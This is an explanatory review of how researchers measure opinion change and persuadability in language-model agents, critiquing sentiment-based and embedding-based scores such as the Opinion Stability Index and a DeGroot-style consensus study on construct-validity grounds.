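# The validity of automated measures of opinion change in AI agents

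## What it means to measure an agent's change of position

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can talk to one another as well as to people. Researchers use these conversations to study how opinions spread, strengthen or weaken in a group. They turn each model into an *agent* by giving it a role, a memory of the conversation and turns in which to speak or act. One experiment can produce thousands of messages, so researchers usually use a program to reduce the text to a number and report a change in the number as a change of opinion. Some programs count positive and negative words. Others compare two texts for similarity, use another model to label them, or collect the agent's own ratings before and after the discussion.

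Two models can swap places in a persuadability ranking depending on what researchers measure. Suttle and Lillis (2026) found this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, when they had 20 model set-ups decide 15 appeal cases that had divided real judges. In their main experiment, each model read two opposing arguments, each written by a different AI advocate. Suttle and Lillis defined persuadability as how much the advocates' identity affected the decision. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, the score is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, which is 0 when each wins half the time and 0.5 when one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of the 20, at 0.08 to 0.09, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large thinking budget scored 0.10 to 0.11.

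In a further experiment, the models first decided each case without arguments and then read a single argument for the opposite side. GPT-5-nano now changed 82% of its decisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11%. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier answer, GPT-5-nano changed 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 55%. Suttle and Lillis suspect that GPT-5-nano could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one and decided partly at random, which looks like firmness on a score that depends only on which advocate won. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed 58% of GPT-5-nano's decisions, which supports their suspicion.

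Other rankings are based on different quantities. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) lists Mistral and Phi-3 among the most pliable models and DeepSeek-R1 among the most resistant, based on a score for the divergence between belief states. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracks six models' stated beliefs over several turns and finds GPT-4o-mini the most resistant. Combining these results into one ranking requires knowing what each score measures.

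### Position, sentiment and tone

A *position*, or *stance*, is whether a speaker is for, against or neutral towards a stated proposition or thing, called the *target*, and how strongly. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. *Sentiment* is how positive or negative a text's wording is, whatever position the text takes, and *tone* is its manner, such as friendly, neutral or hostile.

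AlDayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, define sentiment and stance as separate functions. In its basic form, sentiment depends only on a text T, and Sentiment(T) is positive, negative or neutral. Stance depends on a text T or a user U, and on a target G that the researcher must name in advance. Stance(T, U | G) is favour, against or none. "I am happy" has a sentiment, but it has no stance until somebody says what it is about. Sentiment and stance can differ even when the target is known. For example, people who are sad that a candidate lost express negative sentiment, but they usually supported that candidate.

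Take the proposition that a city should ban cars from its centre, and four statements about it:

- (a) "I support the ban. It would make the streets safer."
- (b) The same position in an angry tone: "I support the damned ban! It would make the bloody streets safer!"
- (c) The same position at four times the length: "I support the ban on cars in the centre of the city. My reason for supporting it is that it would make the streets safer. Safer streets are what the ban would bring, and that is why I support it."
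- (d) "I oppose the ban. It would not make the streets safer."

A valid measure of position gives (a), (b) and (c) similar scores and (d) a different one. This is hard for a program that relies on surface features of the text, because (d) keeps nine of the ten words in (a), while (b) sounds quite different from (a) and (c) is 40 words long.

### What an agent writes, what it reports and what it tends to answer

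An agent's *expressed position* is the one a reader would infer from what it wrote in the discussion. Under Burnham's definition of stance detection, a text expresses support for something when a human who reads it with the relevant context would infer that support. The agent's *reported position* is the one it gives when asked directly, for example on a rating scale. A stable disposition to answer in a certain way across different wordings and settings may underlie both.

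The position an agent expresses can differ from the one it gives in a questionnaire. An agent instructed to defend the car ban will write in its favour, but may still choose the midpoint of a scale when asked for its view. Asking the question can also change the result. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, models were persuaded more easily when they had to state their confidence. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) avoids direct questions because they would make the population "both the thing measured and the instrument". Instead, a model from a different family reads the logged opinions after the run and places each one between −1 and +1. This keeps the measurement from affecting the conversation, but it captures only the expressed position.

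Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to speak loosely of what a chatbot thinks but urges caution, because these systems work so differently from people. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as a belief, and leaves open the possibility that no model meets them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that even if models have degrees of confidence, current experimental techniques may fail to track them.

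This doubt has little bearing on the expressed or the reported position. Readers can agree that a message supports the ban whatever produced it, and a rating of 6 out of 7 is on record whether or not a belief lies behind it. The doubt applies to claims about something more lasting, and experiments can test part of this. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for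 weaker ones.

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the number is a belief. The finding is useful for measuring opinion change either way, because it means a strong model's answers can be coherent enough for "its position" to refer to more than a single reply. But all three areas concern facts with a right answer, so the finding doesn't establish whether answers about what a city *should* do are as coherent.

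### Change, and change because of somebody

*Persuadability* is how much an agent's position changes because of what others say to it. Agents also have some *baseline instability*, meaning that their answers can change when nobody has tried to influence them. Measuring persuadability therefore requires comparing how much an agent's position changes with and without attempts to influence it.

In the standard method for research on human persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a proposition before and after a message, and a control group gives the same two ratings without it. If the mean rating goes from b to a with the message and from b′ to a′ without it, the estimated effect is (a − b) − (a′ − b′). *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, cites a large study in which a single message from a model shifted policy attitudes by about 6 percentage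 points compared with controls. The survey excludes studies that measure persuasion only from properties of the text, without a response from the recipient, a criterion that would rule out much of the research on agents.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 403 Americans rated a proposition from 0 to 100, debated it for three rounds with a chatbot that argued against them, and rated it again. On a scale recoded so that higher ratings were closer to the chatbot's side, the mean rose from 25.41 to 35.78. Persuasion probably accounts for much of this change in reported position, but the experiment cannot show exactly how much. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so there was no control group to show how far ratings would have moved without it. Everyone also started below the midpoint of the recoded scale, and some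 started at the very bottom, where random variation can only raise a rating.

### Construct validity

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. Psychologists call such a quantity a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain the idea with an invented test X, which correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use X to predict sweating without further justification, but needs more evidence to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates at .45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero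 correlations matter as much as the others because they count against ambition as the explanation.

The inference from a 0.2 drop in score to a change of mind is a claim of the same sort and needs the same defence. Cronbach and Meehl also describe gathering evidence by deliberately causing a change and seeing whether the test detects it. This method suits agents well because a researcher can simply assign an agent a new position, whereas causing a change in people is laborious.

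Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence that a score needs. *Convergent evidence* shows that the score agrees with other, independent measures of the same thing. *Discriminant evidence* shows that it does not correlate too highly with measures of different things, which can invalidate a test. They argue that a score needs both because it always reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In an early study of schoolchildren that they re-examine, the method affected the scores far more than the trait did. Pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the same courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

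Two scores from the same transcript can share a method in this way, and both may rise because the messages grew longer. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), who brought these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. In their example, programs that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending by counting arrests as a stand-in for crimes will agree with one another and share the same error. Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar outputs. They mention a respected New York teacher whom one scoring model gave 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Like Cronbach and Meehl, they insist that validity is a matter of degree.

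AI researchers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare language models. Of the articles that introduced them, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to make sure a benchmark measures the phenomenon it targets and nothing else. An opinion about a car ban is also harder to score, because it has no correct answer to compare against, as most of those benchmarks did.

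### Four tests for an opinion-change score

For scores of opinion change, these ideas come down to four tests:

1. The score moves when the position moves.
2. It stays still when only the tone or the length changes.
3. It shows the direction of the change.
4. It agrees with human readers.

They are minimum requirements. A score that passes them all can still mislead about persuadability if the experiment has no control condition.

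*Belief Engine* (2026) tests whether a score moves with position by assigning an agent 21 positions between −1 and +1 on each of ten propositions and collecting three responses at each position. A judge that does not know the assigned position then scores the responses. In an earlier check on compulsory voting, with 201 positions, the assigned and judged positions correlated at .967 with a slope of about 0.86, so the judged position moved slightly less than the assigned one. This is good evidence that the score tracks position in clean, isolated statements. However, the ten-proposition version gave the agent no conversation history, and a message in the middle of a debate, full of replies and concessions, is harder to score.

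Checking that a score is unaffected by tone and length requires changing only those, as statements (b) and (c) do. Anger may hint at a stronger view (Burnham allows that sentiment can inform intensity), so (b) could defensibly score as slightly firmer support than (a), but not as closer to (d). Liu and colleagues ran a comparable check on a classifier of toxic language. Its scores were far higher in debates on "Social Media Makes People Stupid" than in debates on government surveillance. When the researchers replaced the topic words with neutral paraphrases, the difference shrank by roughly 90%. Participants had been repeating the word "stupid" from the proposition, and the classifier had counted it as hostility.

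Measures of distance do not show the direction of a change. Suppose an agent puts the probability that the ban is a good idea at 50% before a debate and 70% after it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, would have the same value if the agent had dropped to 30% instead. An agent that an argument won over therefore looks as persuadable as one that it repelled. The mean divergences in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* cannot distinguish the two cases without further information.

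Human readers are the natural standard for an expressed position, since the definition refers to them. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compares an automated stance score with human ratings of 100 messages that agents wrote about climate change, and reports a moderate correlation. The score was accurate for messages that humans rated at the top of the agreement scale and noisier for sceptical ones. This is a problem for studying change, because agents that move from agreement to doubt also move into the range where the score is less reliable. Human readers also disagree with each other. Burnham found conflicting human labels on 19.5% of the texts that mentioned Donald Trump and on 34.0% of those that did not, so readers need to know the target and the context as much as programs do.

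Agreement about single messages does not guarantee agreement about change. Liu and colleagues scored each participant's turns with a *model judge*, a language model that grades another writer's text, and with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts used in similar ways close together. The judge's scores for individual turns correlated at .55 and .65 with two embedding scores. The researchers then measured change by subtracting each person's first turn score from the last. Change in the judge's scores modestly tracked change in the person's own ratings, but change in the stance-tuned embedding scores did not track it significantly. Some of the gap may be real, because what people write in a debate and what they report afterwards are different things. But subtraction also removes much of what a person's turns have in common and keeps the noise of both measurements, so a score that is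 good enough to sort supporters from opponents may be too coarse to show that one of them has changed position.

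## The Opinion Stability Index and its ranking of influenceable models

The Opinion Stability Index, one of the most elaborate scores of opinion change, comes from *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2026). It combines a comment's sentiment, its embedding and an estimate of how far it compresses. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system will follow human values, and that a varied population of agents that keep one another in check would be safer than a uniform one. This only works if agents can influence each other, so the researchers tried to measure how easily each agent changes its opinion.

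The researchers ran debates on ten ethical questions, once among proprietary models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and once among open models, which anyone can download. The questions covered subjects such as basic income, euthanasia, factory farming and free speech. Agents took turns and remembered the last ten comments. Each debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes or when the agents began to repeat themselves, whichever came first. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in all.

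Each group also contained provocateurs, which the researchers call red agents. A human expert in AI ethics provoked the proprietary models. In the other group, two open models filled this role. Mistral-OpenOrca generated aggressive arguments against human-centred values, and TinyLlama generated extreme proposals such as government by AI. The researchers planned provocations at 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate.

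The open models changed their opinions often and the proprietary models rarely, as measured by the index. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the proprietary models' stability to the safety rules that companies build into them. They also rank the models in each group by number of changes, with LLaMA as the most influenceable proprietary model and openchat as the most influenceable open one.

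### How the index works

The formulas are in a separate document, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, in which Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues define the index of a comment as:

OSI = 0.4 × semantic stability + 0.3 × complexity stability + 0.3 × sentiment stability

An agent's first comment on a topic gets an index of 1, and lower values mean less stability. The three components are:

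- Semantic stability is 1 − cosine(e, c), where e is the embedding of the comment and c is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the seven previous comments.
- Complexity stability is 1 − |κ − κ′| / (κmax − κmin), where κ and κ′ estimate the length of the shortest program that could produce the comment and the one before it.
- Sentiment stability is 1 − |s − s′|, where s and s′ are the sentiment scores of the two comments, from −1 to 1, according to a word-list program called VADER.

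The first formula makes sense if "cosine" means cosine distance, which the accompanying text says this component uses. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way, so a comment that matches its context perfectly gets a semantic stability of 1, as it should. If "cosine" had its usual meaning, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, the same comment would get 0. The same correction applies to the two influence scores described below.

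A sharp enough change of tone can affect the index more than a complete change of subject, even though content has the largest weight, because the components have different ranges. Sentiment can change by 2, from −1 to 1, which would lower the index by 0.6. A fall in semantic similarity from 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.4. Complexity has the same weight as sentiment, but the largest possible change in it lowers the index by 0.3, half as much as sentiment can.

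### No target and no direction

The index is calculated from comments alone, without reference to the question under debate, so it doesn't measure opinion on a particular target. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it also doesn't measure the direction of change, because two of its components use absolute differences and the third uses a distance.

In an invented example, an agent supports the car ban from the previous section and defends it angrily and at greater length when a provocateur attacks it. Its sentiment score falls from 0.9 to −0.3, its complexity changes by 40% of the range, and its similarity to the context is 0.6. Its index is 0.24 + 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.36, which suggests a change of opinion if the threshold is 0.5. A second agent politely switches from supporting the ban to opposing it. It uses much the same vocabulary, so its similarity is 0.8, and its complexity changes by 5%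 of the range and its sentiment by 0.1. Its index is 0.32 + 0.285 + 0.27 = 0.875, so it appears stable even though it is the only one of the two that changed its position.

Some of the debates had no clear position to change. Six of the ten questions are yes-or-no, such as whether people should have a right to medically assisted euthanasia. Three are open questions about the best solution or approach, or about how humanity can provide clean water, food and healthcare fairly. The remaining one combines an open question about the responsibilities of AI with a yes-or-no question about regulating it. An agent that recommends desalination in one comment and better irrigation in the next may have changed its mind, or may just be adding to its list. The index provides no definition that would let a human reader tell which.

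Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also had an *alignment score*, which they left out of the index. It compares each comment's embedding with embeddings that stand for agreement with or divergence from human-centred and ecological values. It adds the similarities to the two kinds of agreement and subtracts the similarities to the two kinds of divergence, with weights of 0.3 for human-centred values and 0.2 for ecological ones. These values are much broader than the debate questions, and nobody has shown that the embeddings represent them well, but a change in the score would at least indicate which way an agent had moved relative to these values.

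### The seven previous comments

Semantic stability compares what an agent writes now with what it wrote before only if the window of seven comments contains that agent's comments alone. The researchers describe the context as a kind of conversational memory that reflects the recent flow of the debate, which suggests that it includes everyone's comments.

An agent's own earlier views would then have little effect on the score. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, lists six speakers, including the human, in its chart of the proprietary debates. If six speakers take turns in a fixed order, the window contains one comment by the agent and six by others. The results for the open group mention eleven models. If all eleven took part in every debate, the agent's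 last comment was eleven places back and the window contained none of its comments.

In that case semantic stability measures how much an agent sounds like the other speakers. It gives a low score to an agent that keeps its position while the others move away and a high score to one that gives in and echoes them, which is the reverse of what a measure of influenceability should do. The two groups would also differ before any persuasion took place, because only the proprietary models would have a comment of their own to resemble.

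The window could instead contain only the agent's own comments. This fits the rest of the index better, since the researchers calculate it separately for each agent and topic. But in a 50-comment debate, an agent makes only about eight comments if there are six speakers and four or five if there are eleven, so the window would almost never be full.

Tone also affects this component through the weighting. In the earlier version, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give the full formula for the context. Each previous comment gets more weight if its embedding and sentiment are similar to those of the current comment. They also add a vector that marks the position of each earlier comment, but they compare the result with the current embedding without such a vector, so even exact repetition across all seven comments would normally fall short of a perfect score.

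### A threshold that finds changes in any debate

The index becomes a count of opinion changes through a simple rule. An agent has changed its opinion if its index is below a threshold and the index of its previous comment was not. The researchers set the threshold separately for each topic:

threshold = median − 0.5 × (Q75 − Q25)

A quarter of the scores fall below Q25, the lower quartile, and a quarter fall above Q75, the upper quartile. A result under 0.3 is raised to 0.3, and a result over 0.7 is lowered to 0.7.

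In a debate with a median of 0.60 and quartiles of 0.50 and 0.70, the threshold is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, which is the lower quartile. The same is true of any symmetric distribution, because its lower quartile lies half the interquartile range below the median. A quarter of the comments would therefore fall below the threshold even if the agents only repeated themselves with small variations and never met a provocateur.

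A comment counts as a new change only if its score is below the threshold and the previous comment's score was not. If successive scores are independent, the chance of this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. The formulas compare each comment with the one before it, so one odd comment lowers both its own index and the next comment's. Low scores will therefore tend to come in pairs, which could make the real figure somewhat lower. It could also be higher, because the index cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below it. If the scores have a long lower tail, the threshold will usually lie above the lower quartile, and more than a quarter of the comments will fall under it.

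The researchers present the threshold as a way to adjust for topics on which opinions naturally fluctuate more. But it adjusts so strongly that a debate with many real changes of opinion could produce the same count of changes as a debate with none.

The number can vary only because the threshold is limited to between 0.3 and 0.7. Two groups of agents could have symmetric scores and the same median index of 0.80. If the steadier group has quartiles of 0.76 and 0.84, the formula gives a threshold of 0.76, which the upper limit reduces to 0.70. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 5% of comments fall below that threshold and about 4% count as new changes. If the other group has quartiles of 0.70 and 0.90, the formula gives a threshold of exactly 0.70, so a quarter of comments fall below it and about 19% count as new changes. The second group appears to change its opinion more than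 four times as often, although the two groups differ only in how much their scores vary.

Even without the limits, a single threshold for both groups on each topic would have a similar effect, because most of the low scores would come from the more variable group. The fixed threshold of 0.5 in one passage of the 2025 version would have a similar effect too.

The open models' comments varied more than the proprietary models' did. In the supplement, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that sentiment in the open group rose and fell by as much as about 0.4, while in the proprietary group it rarely fell by more than 0.1. The cosine distances between consecutive comments were mostly under 0.4 for proprietary models and reached 1.0 for open ones. The count of opinion changes can't show whether the greater variation came from persuasion, from less capable models wandering off the subject, or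 from mixing general models with ones built for programming and mathematics, such as deepseek-coder and wizard-math.

### Counts, rates and the ranking

The ranking orders models by how many changes they made, without dividing by how many comments they wrote. Under the 19% rule, and with every first comment fixed at 1, an agent that makes eight comments in a debate will show about 1.4 changes from random variation alone, and one that makes sixteen will show about 2.9. The supplement reports one or two changes per agent and topic where the human provocateur had an influence, and up to three to five in the open group. Differences of that size could reflect how many comments each model wrote.

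Figures in the 2025 version suggest that the open models wrote far more comments than the proprietary ones. The sentiment scores of all comments add up to 486.62 in the open group and 139.72 in the proprietary group. No comment can score more than 1, so the open models wrote at least 487. The proprietary models probably wrote a few hundred at most. Most of their comments scored between 0.9 and 1.0, so if they had written 500, half of those would already contribute at least 225. The other half would have to average about −0.34 to bring the total down to 139.72, but the researchers describe negative comments as occasional outliers.

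There are other reasons not to read much into the order of the models. The researchers don't report repeated runs of the debates or error margins. The supplement's list of selected open models omits Openchat, which tops the open ranking, and Mistral-OpenOrca, one of the two provocateurs. LLaMA tops the proprietary ranking, but the first entry on the list of open models is also a LLaMA model, so LLaMA's position is hard to use as evidence about proprietary models in particular.

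The groups are also hard to compare because they faced different provocateurs. One group faced a person, whose comments were labelled as human, and the other faced two language models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues mention the two provocateurs as a likely reason for the open models' greater variability. Separating the effect of the model from that of the provocation would require an experiment that put both groups through the same provocations.

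### Attributing changes to provocateurs

To measure influence, the researchers had to count opinion changes and decide which ones the provocateurs had caused. They attributed a change to a provocateur if either of two scores was high enough, and otherwise labeled its cause "other".

The simpler one is the *Proximity Influence Score*, which averages two comments' closeness in time and the similarity of their embeddings. Time runs from 0 at the start of a debate to 1 at the end. Closeness in time is 1 − |t − t_red| / 0.1, where t is the time of the agent's comment and t_red is the time of the nearest provocation. Only provocations within 0.1 of the agent's comment count. The score must exceed 0.6.

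In a debate of 50 comments, neighbouring comments are 1/49, or about 0.02, apart. The closeness of the comment next to a provocation is then about 0.80, so a similarity of just over 0.40 is enough to pass. The requirement rises quickly with distance:

| Comments away from the provocation | Closeness in time | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
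| 4 | 0.18 | more than 1, so impossible |

A similarity of 0.40 is a low threshold for two comments on the same question. In the proprietary group, most distances between consecutive comments were below 0.4, meaning similarities above 0.6. If those figures are typical of the comments around a provocation, nearly every change right next to one will be attributed to the provocateur, as will some changes two places away.

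The formula also does not account for the order of comments. The supplement specifies a window of plus or minus 0.1, so the formula can attribute a change of opinion to a provocation that came later. Restricting the window to earlier provocations would fix this, but it would not show that the agent would have kept its opinion without the provocation.

The number of provocateurs also affects the result. Each provocation has a comment before it and one after it, so two provocateurs who speak at separate moments create twice as many neighbouring comments as one does. If they always speak one after the other, they create only as many as one would. If provocateurs also take ordinary turns, the score can cover most of the debate. With six speakers in a fixed order, every comment is within three places of one by the human, except perhaps a few at the very start or end.

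The other measure, the *Red Agent Influence Score*, is meant to detect delayed effects. It correlates changes in the agent's index with the size of shifts in a provocateur's embeddings, over a lag of 5% to 30% of the debate. The score is 0.7 times this correlation, plus 0.3 times the greatest similarity between the two speakers' comments if that similarity is above 0.5. A score above 0.5 counts as influence.

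The sign of the correlation is a problem. If a provocateur's large shifts destabilise an agent, the agent's index should fall, making the correlation negative. A correlation of −0.8 with perfect similarity gives −0.56 + 0.30 = −0.26, well below the cutoff. A correlation of +0.8 gives 0.56 and passes even with zero similarity, although the agent became *more* stable after the provocateur's largest shifts. Elsewhere, the supplement treats strong correlations of either sign as significant. If the researchers' program uses the absolute value, it will detect real disruptions, but it will also count increases in stability as influence.

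Each lag window also seems to contain too little data for a correlation. The window spans a quarter of the debate, and the scheduled provocations are a fifth of the debate apart, so at most two fit into one window, giving a single shift. The provocateurs may have spoken more often than scheduled, or the researchers may have combined several windows, but they do not explain which values they correlated.

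A debate without provocateurs would have provided the missing baseline. An easier check would use the existing transcripts, treating randomly chosen ordinary comments as provocations and counting how many changes the two scores attribute to them. If that number is close to the number for the real provocateurs, the scores are measuring little more than timing and shared subject matter.

Accounts for readers outside the field left out these qualifications. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), an announcement by the senior author's university, describes the open models as "more easily influenced". Dolan (2026), in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, goes further, saying that the researchers calculated whether a provocateur's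 comments had "directly caused" a shift, which a score based on timing and similarity cannot establish. The results allow conflicting interpretations even within the earlier version of the study. Its results section reports that the human provocateur rarely changed a proprietary model's opinion, while its conclusion describes proprietary models as "more sensitive to human intervention".

### The researchers' checks

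Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues defend their method by arguing that several complementary signals reduce the bias of any single one, and by pointing to their own audit of part of the results. In the supplement, they describe tracing the scores for a selection of debates back to the conversations, with particular attention to difficult cases such as implicit changes of stance and comments whose complexity changed without their content. They consider combining the signals with this audit stronger than relying only on subjective judgements.

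The first argument is not persuasive because the signals are not independent. An angry outburst can change sentiment, embedding and complexity at once without any change of position. The influence scores are not independent of the index either. One score uses changes in the index as an input, and both use the same kind of embeddings as the index's semantic component. This is the shared-method problem that Campbell and Fiske identified.

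The audit is a better idea because someone read the debates. But the researchers do not report how many comments they checked or how often they agreed with the index. They knew what the study was meant to test, and they do not mention any independent raters. They also used the audit to adjust the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which may have improved the index but means the audit cannot serve as an independent test of it. For that, they would have needed to try the final weights on debates they had not used to choose them.

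Other research on agents shows that such a test can be small. For *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, the researchers also did the human ratings themselves, and they rated only 100 messages on one topic by one kind of model. But they used a five-point scale that named the proposition, and the paper reports how well their ratings correlated with the automated score. For *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark for how opinions develop among role-playing agents, the researchers measured how well human annotators agreed with one another on 400 randomly chosen messages from all topics. In a separate manual check, people agreed with the language model's labels about 90% of the time.

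A similar test of the Opinion Stability Index would need pairs of comments by the same agent, some from moments when the index fell below the threshold and some from moments when it did not. Independent readers who had not seen the index would judge whether the agent's answer to the debate question had changed, and in which direction. If they found changes about equally often in both sets, the number of threshold crossings would be useless as a measure of opinion change.

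### Findings that do not depend on the index

The study still usefully describes how the two groups talked. The open models' comments varied more in tone and content. When the researchers grouped comments by the similarity of their embeddings, they found more than 12 clusters in the open group and at most 5 in the proprietary group. The open group had more models and comments, which may explain part of this difference, but the result fits the claim that this open group produced more diverse text. It doesn't settle whether that diversity makes a population of agents safer. The senior author, Hector Zenil, told Dolan that the results were "a proof of principle" from a simplified setting.

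The most direct evidence about the provocateurs comes from a simpler count in the 2025 version, in which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recorded when agents explicitly agreed or disagreed with a named speaker. The proprietary models often disagreed with the human provocateur, though politely, and sometimes agreed. Several open models rejected TinyLlama's proposals, while few objected to Mistral-OpenOrca. Two models, qwen and dolphin-phi, often agreed with both provocateurs. These counts do not show that any agent changed position, because an agent may have agreed with the provocateur from the start, but they do support the conclusion that the proprietary models openly resisted much of the provocation.

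The article's claim that open models are easier to influence relies on the index and, given the index's faults, has little support at present. Those faults don't affect the article's mathematical argument that perfect alignment is impossible, which doesn't use the index. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could label each agent's position on the yes-or-no questions and count how many of the recorded changes were changes of opinion.

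## Sentiment scores used as opinions in networks of agents

Sentiment has a weight of 0.3 in the Opinion Stability Index, but some studies of agent networks measure opinion by sentiment alone. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues test whether groups of language models influence one another as a classical theory predicts. They give every message an opinion score using what they call sentiment analysis, and find that the agents come to agree, though not on the opinion the theory predicts.

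### The averaging model and the experiment

In the theory that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's opinion is a number. In every round, the agent replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours'. If the network is well enough connected, all agents end up with the same number, an average of the starting opinions that gives more weight to the more central agents.

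In symbols, x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) lists the opinions in round t and each row of W holds one agent's weights, which add up to 1. The speed of convergence depends on |λ₂|, the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of W, which tends to be smaller in better-connected networks. Disagreement should halve in about ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|) rounds, which is roughly three rounds if |λ₂| is 0.8 and between six and seven if it is 0.9.

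Yazici and colleagues ran 80-round discussions among 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The eight topics included bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. A prompt told each agent whether to start for, against or neutral on the topic, and whether to be self-confident or open-minded. In the 315 main experiments, the prompt also told self-confident agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and open-minded agents to give theirs 60%. In each round, every agent read its own and its neighbours' last messages, then wrote a new one.

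OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, a model that took no part in the discussions, scored each message with a whole number from −3 ("against") to 3 ("for"). The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale is about 0.17 on the new one.

The agents' scores converged. In the bitcoin discussions, their standard deviation fell from around 0.4 to about 0.1. Across all topics, it ended at 0.083 on average, or half a step. In 108 further experiments without numerical weights in the prompt, it ended at 0.165. The time disagreement took to halve also closely matched the theory.

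But the groups' final opinions missed the predicted value by 0.32 (the root mean squared error), and the theory correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. With 20 starting positions drawn evenly from the three options, the weighted average will nearly always be close to the midpoint, so the theory mostly predicted that groups would stay neutral, and most evidently did not. In 150 experiments with lopsided starting positions, groups discussing bitcoin could turn against it even when most agents had started in favour, while those discussing veganism leaned towards support. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the model acquired these biases in training.

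### Which results depend on what the score measures

A scale from "against" to "for" measures stance, even if it is called a sentiment scale. If the scoring prompt named the topic and asked for the author's position on it, gpt-5-nano was detecting stance, and tone matters only where it caused scoring errors. If the prompt asked how positive each message was, tone could account for much of the score. The paper does not print the prompt or compare the scores with human judgements. It does allow for noise in the scoring by taking each agent's final opinion as the average of its scores over the last ten rounds.

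One of the paper's own figures offers indirect evidence that the scorer probably told supporters from opponents quite well at the start. The standard deviation of the opening scores was around 0.4. It would have been about 0.41 if the scorer had placed every opening message exactly where the prompt had assigned it, at 0, 0.5 or 1. Tone and position probably matched at that point, because an agent told to oppose bitcoin will write unpleasant things about it. They can diverge later, once agents start to concede points and thank each other.

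If the scores followed tone, the result about speed would still hold, but it would describe the spread of tone rather than opinions. Anything that agents pick up from their neighbours, including a friendly manner or a favourite phrase, should spread at a rate that depends on who reads whom. The convergence would also be in tone, and twenty copies of one model that read each other's messages for 80 rounds could easily come to sound alike while still disagreeing.

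The result about where groups settle would be the most doubtful. A discussion of bitcoin is likely to mention fraud, crashes and wasted electricity, and one of veganism to mention health and compassion. An agent that wrote "Bitcoin is worth owning despite the fraud and the crashes" would sound more negative than it did in round one but would still be in favour. Scores based on tone could therefore drift down for bitcoin and up for veganism with no change of position, which would look like a bias in the model's opinions. For the same reason, it would be doubtful whether the theory's prediction had failed.

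Even perfect sentiment scores would leave open how much of the agents' final position comes from their neighbours. Yazici and colleagues report no condition in which agents read only their own earlier messages, so some of the movement could come from Gemini returning to its usual view after rewriting its answer 80 times. The network does clearly affect the speed of the movement.

The researchers have published the discussions, which contain more than 1.2 million responses. Human readers could rate the position taken in a few hundred of these responses without seeing the sentiment scores. Responses from the last rounds would be the most useful, because tone and position are most likely to have diverged by then.

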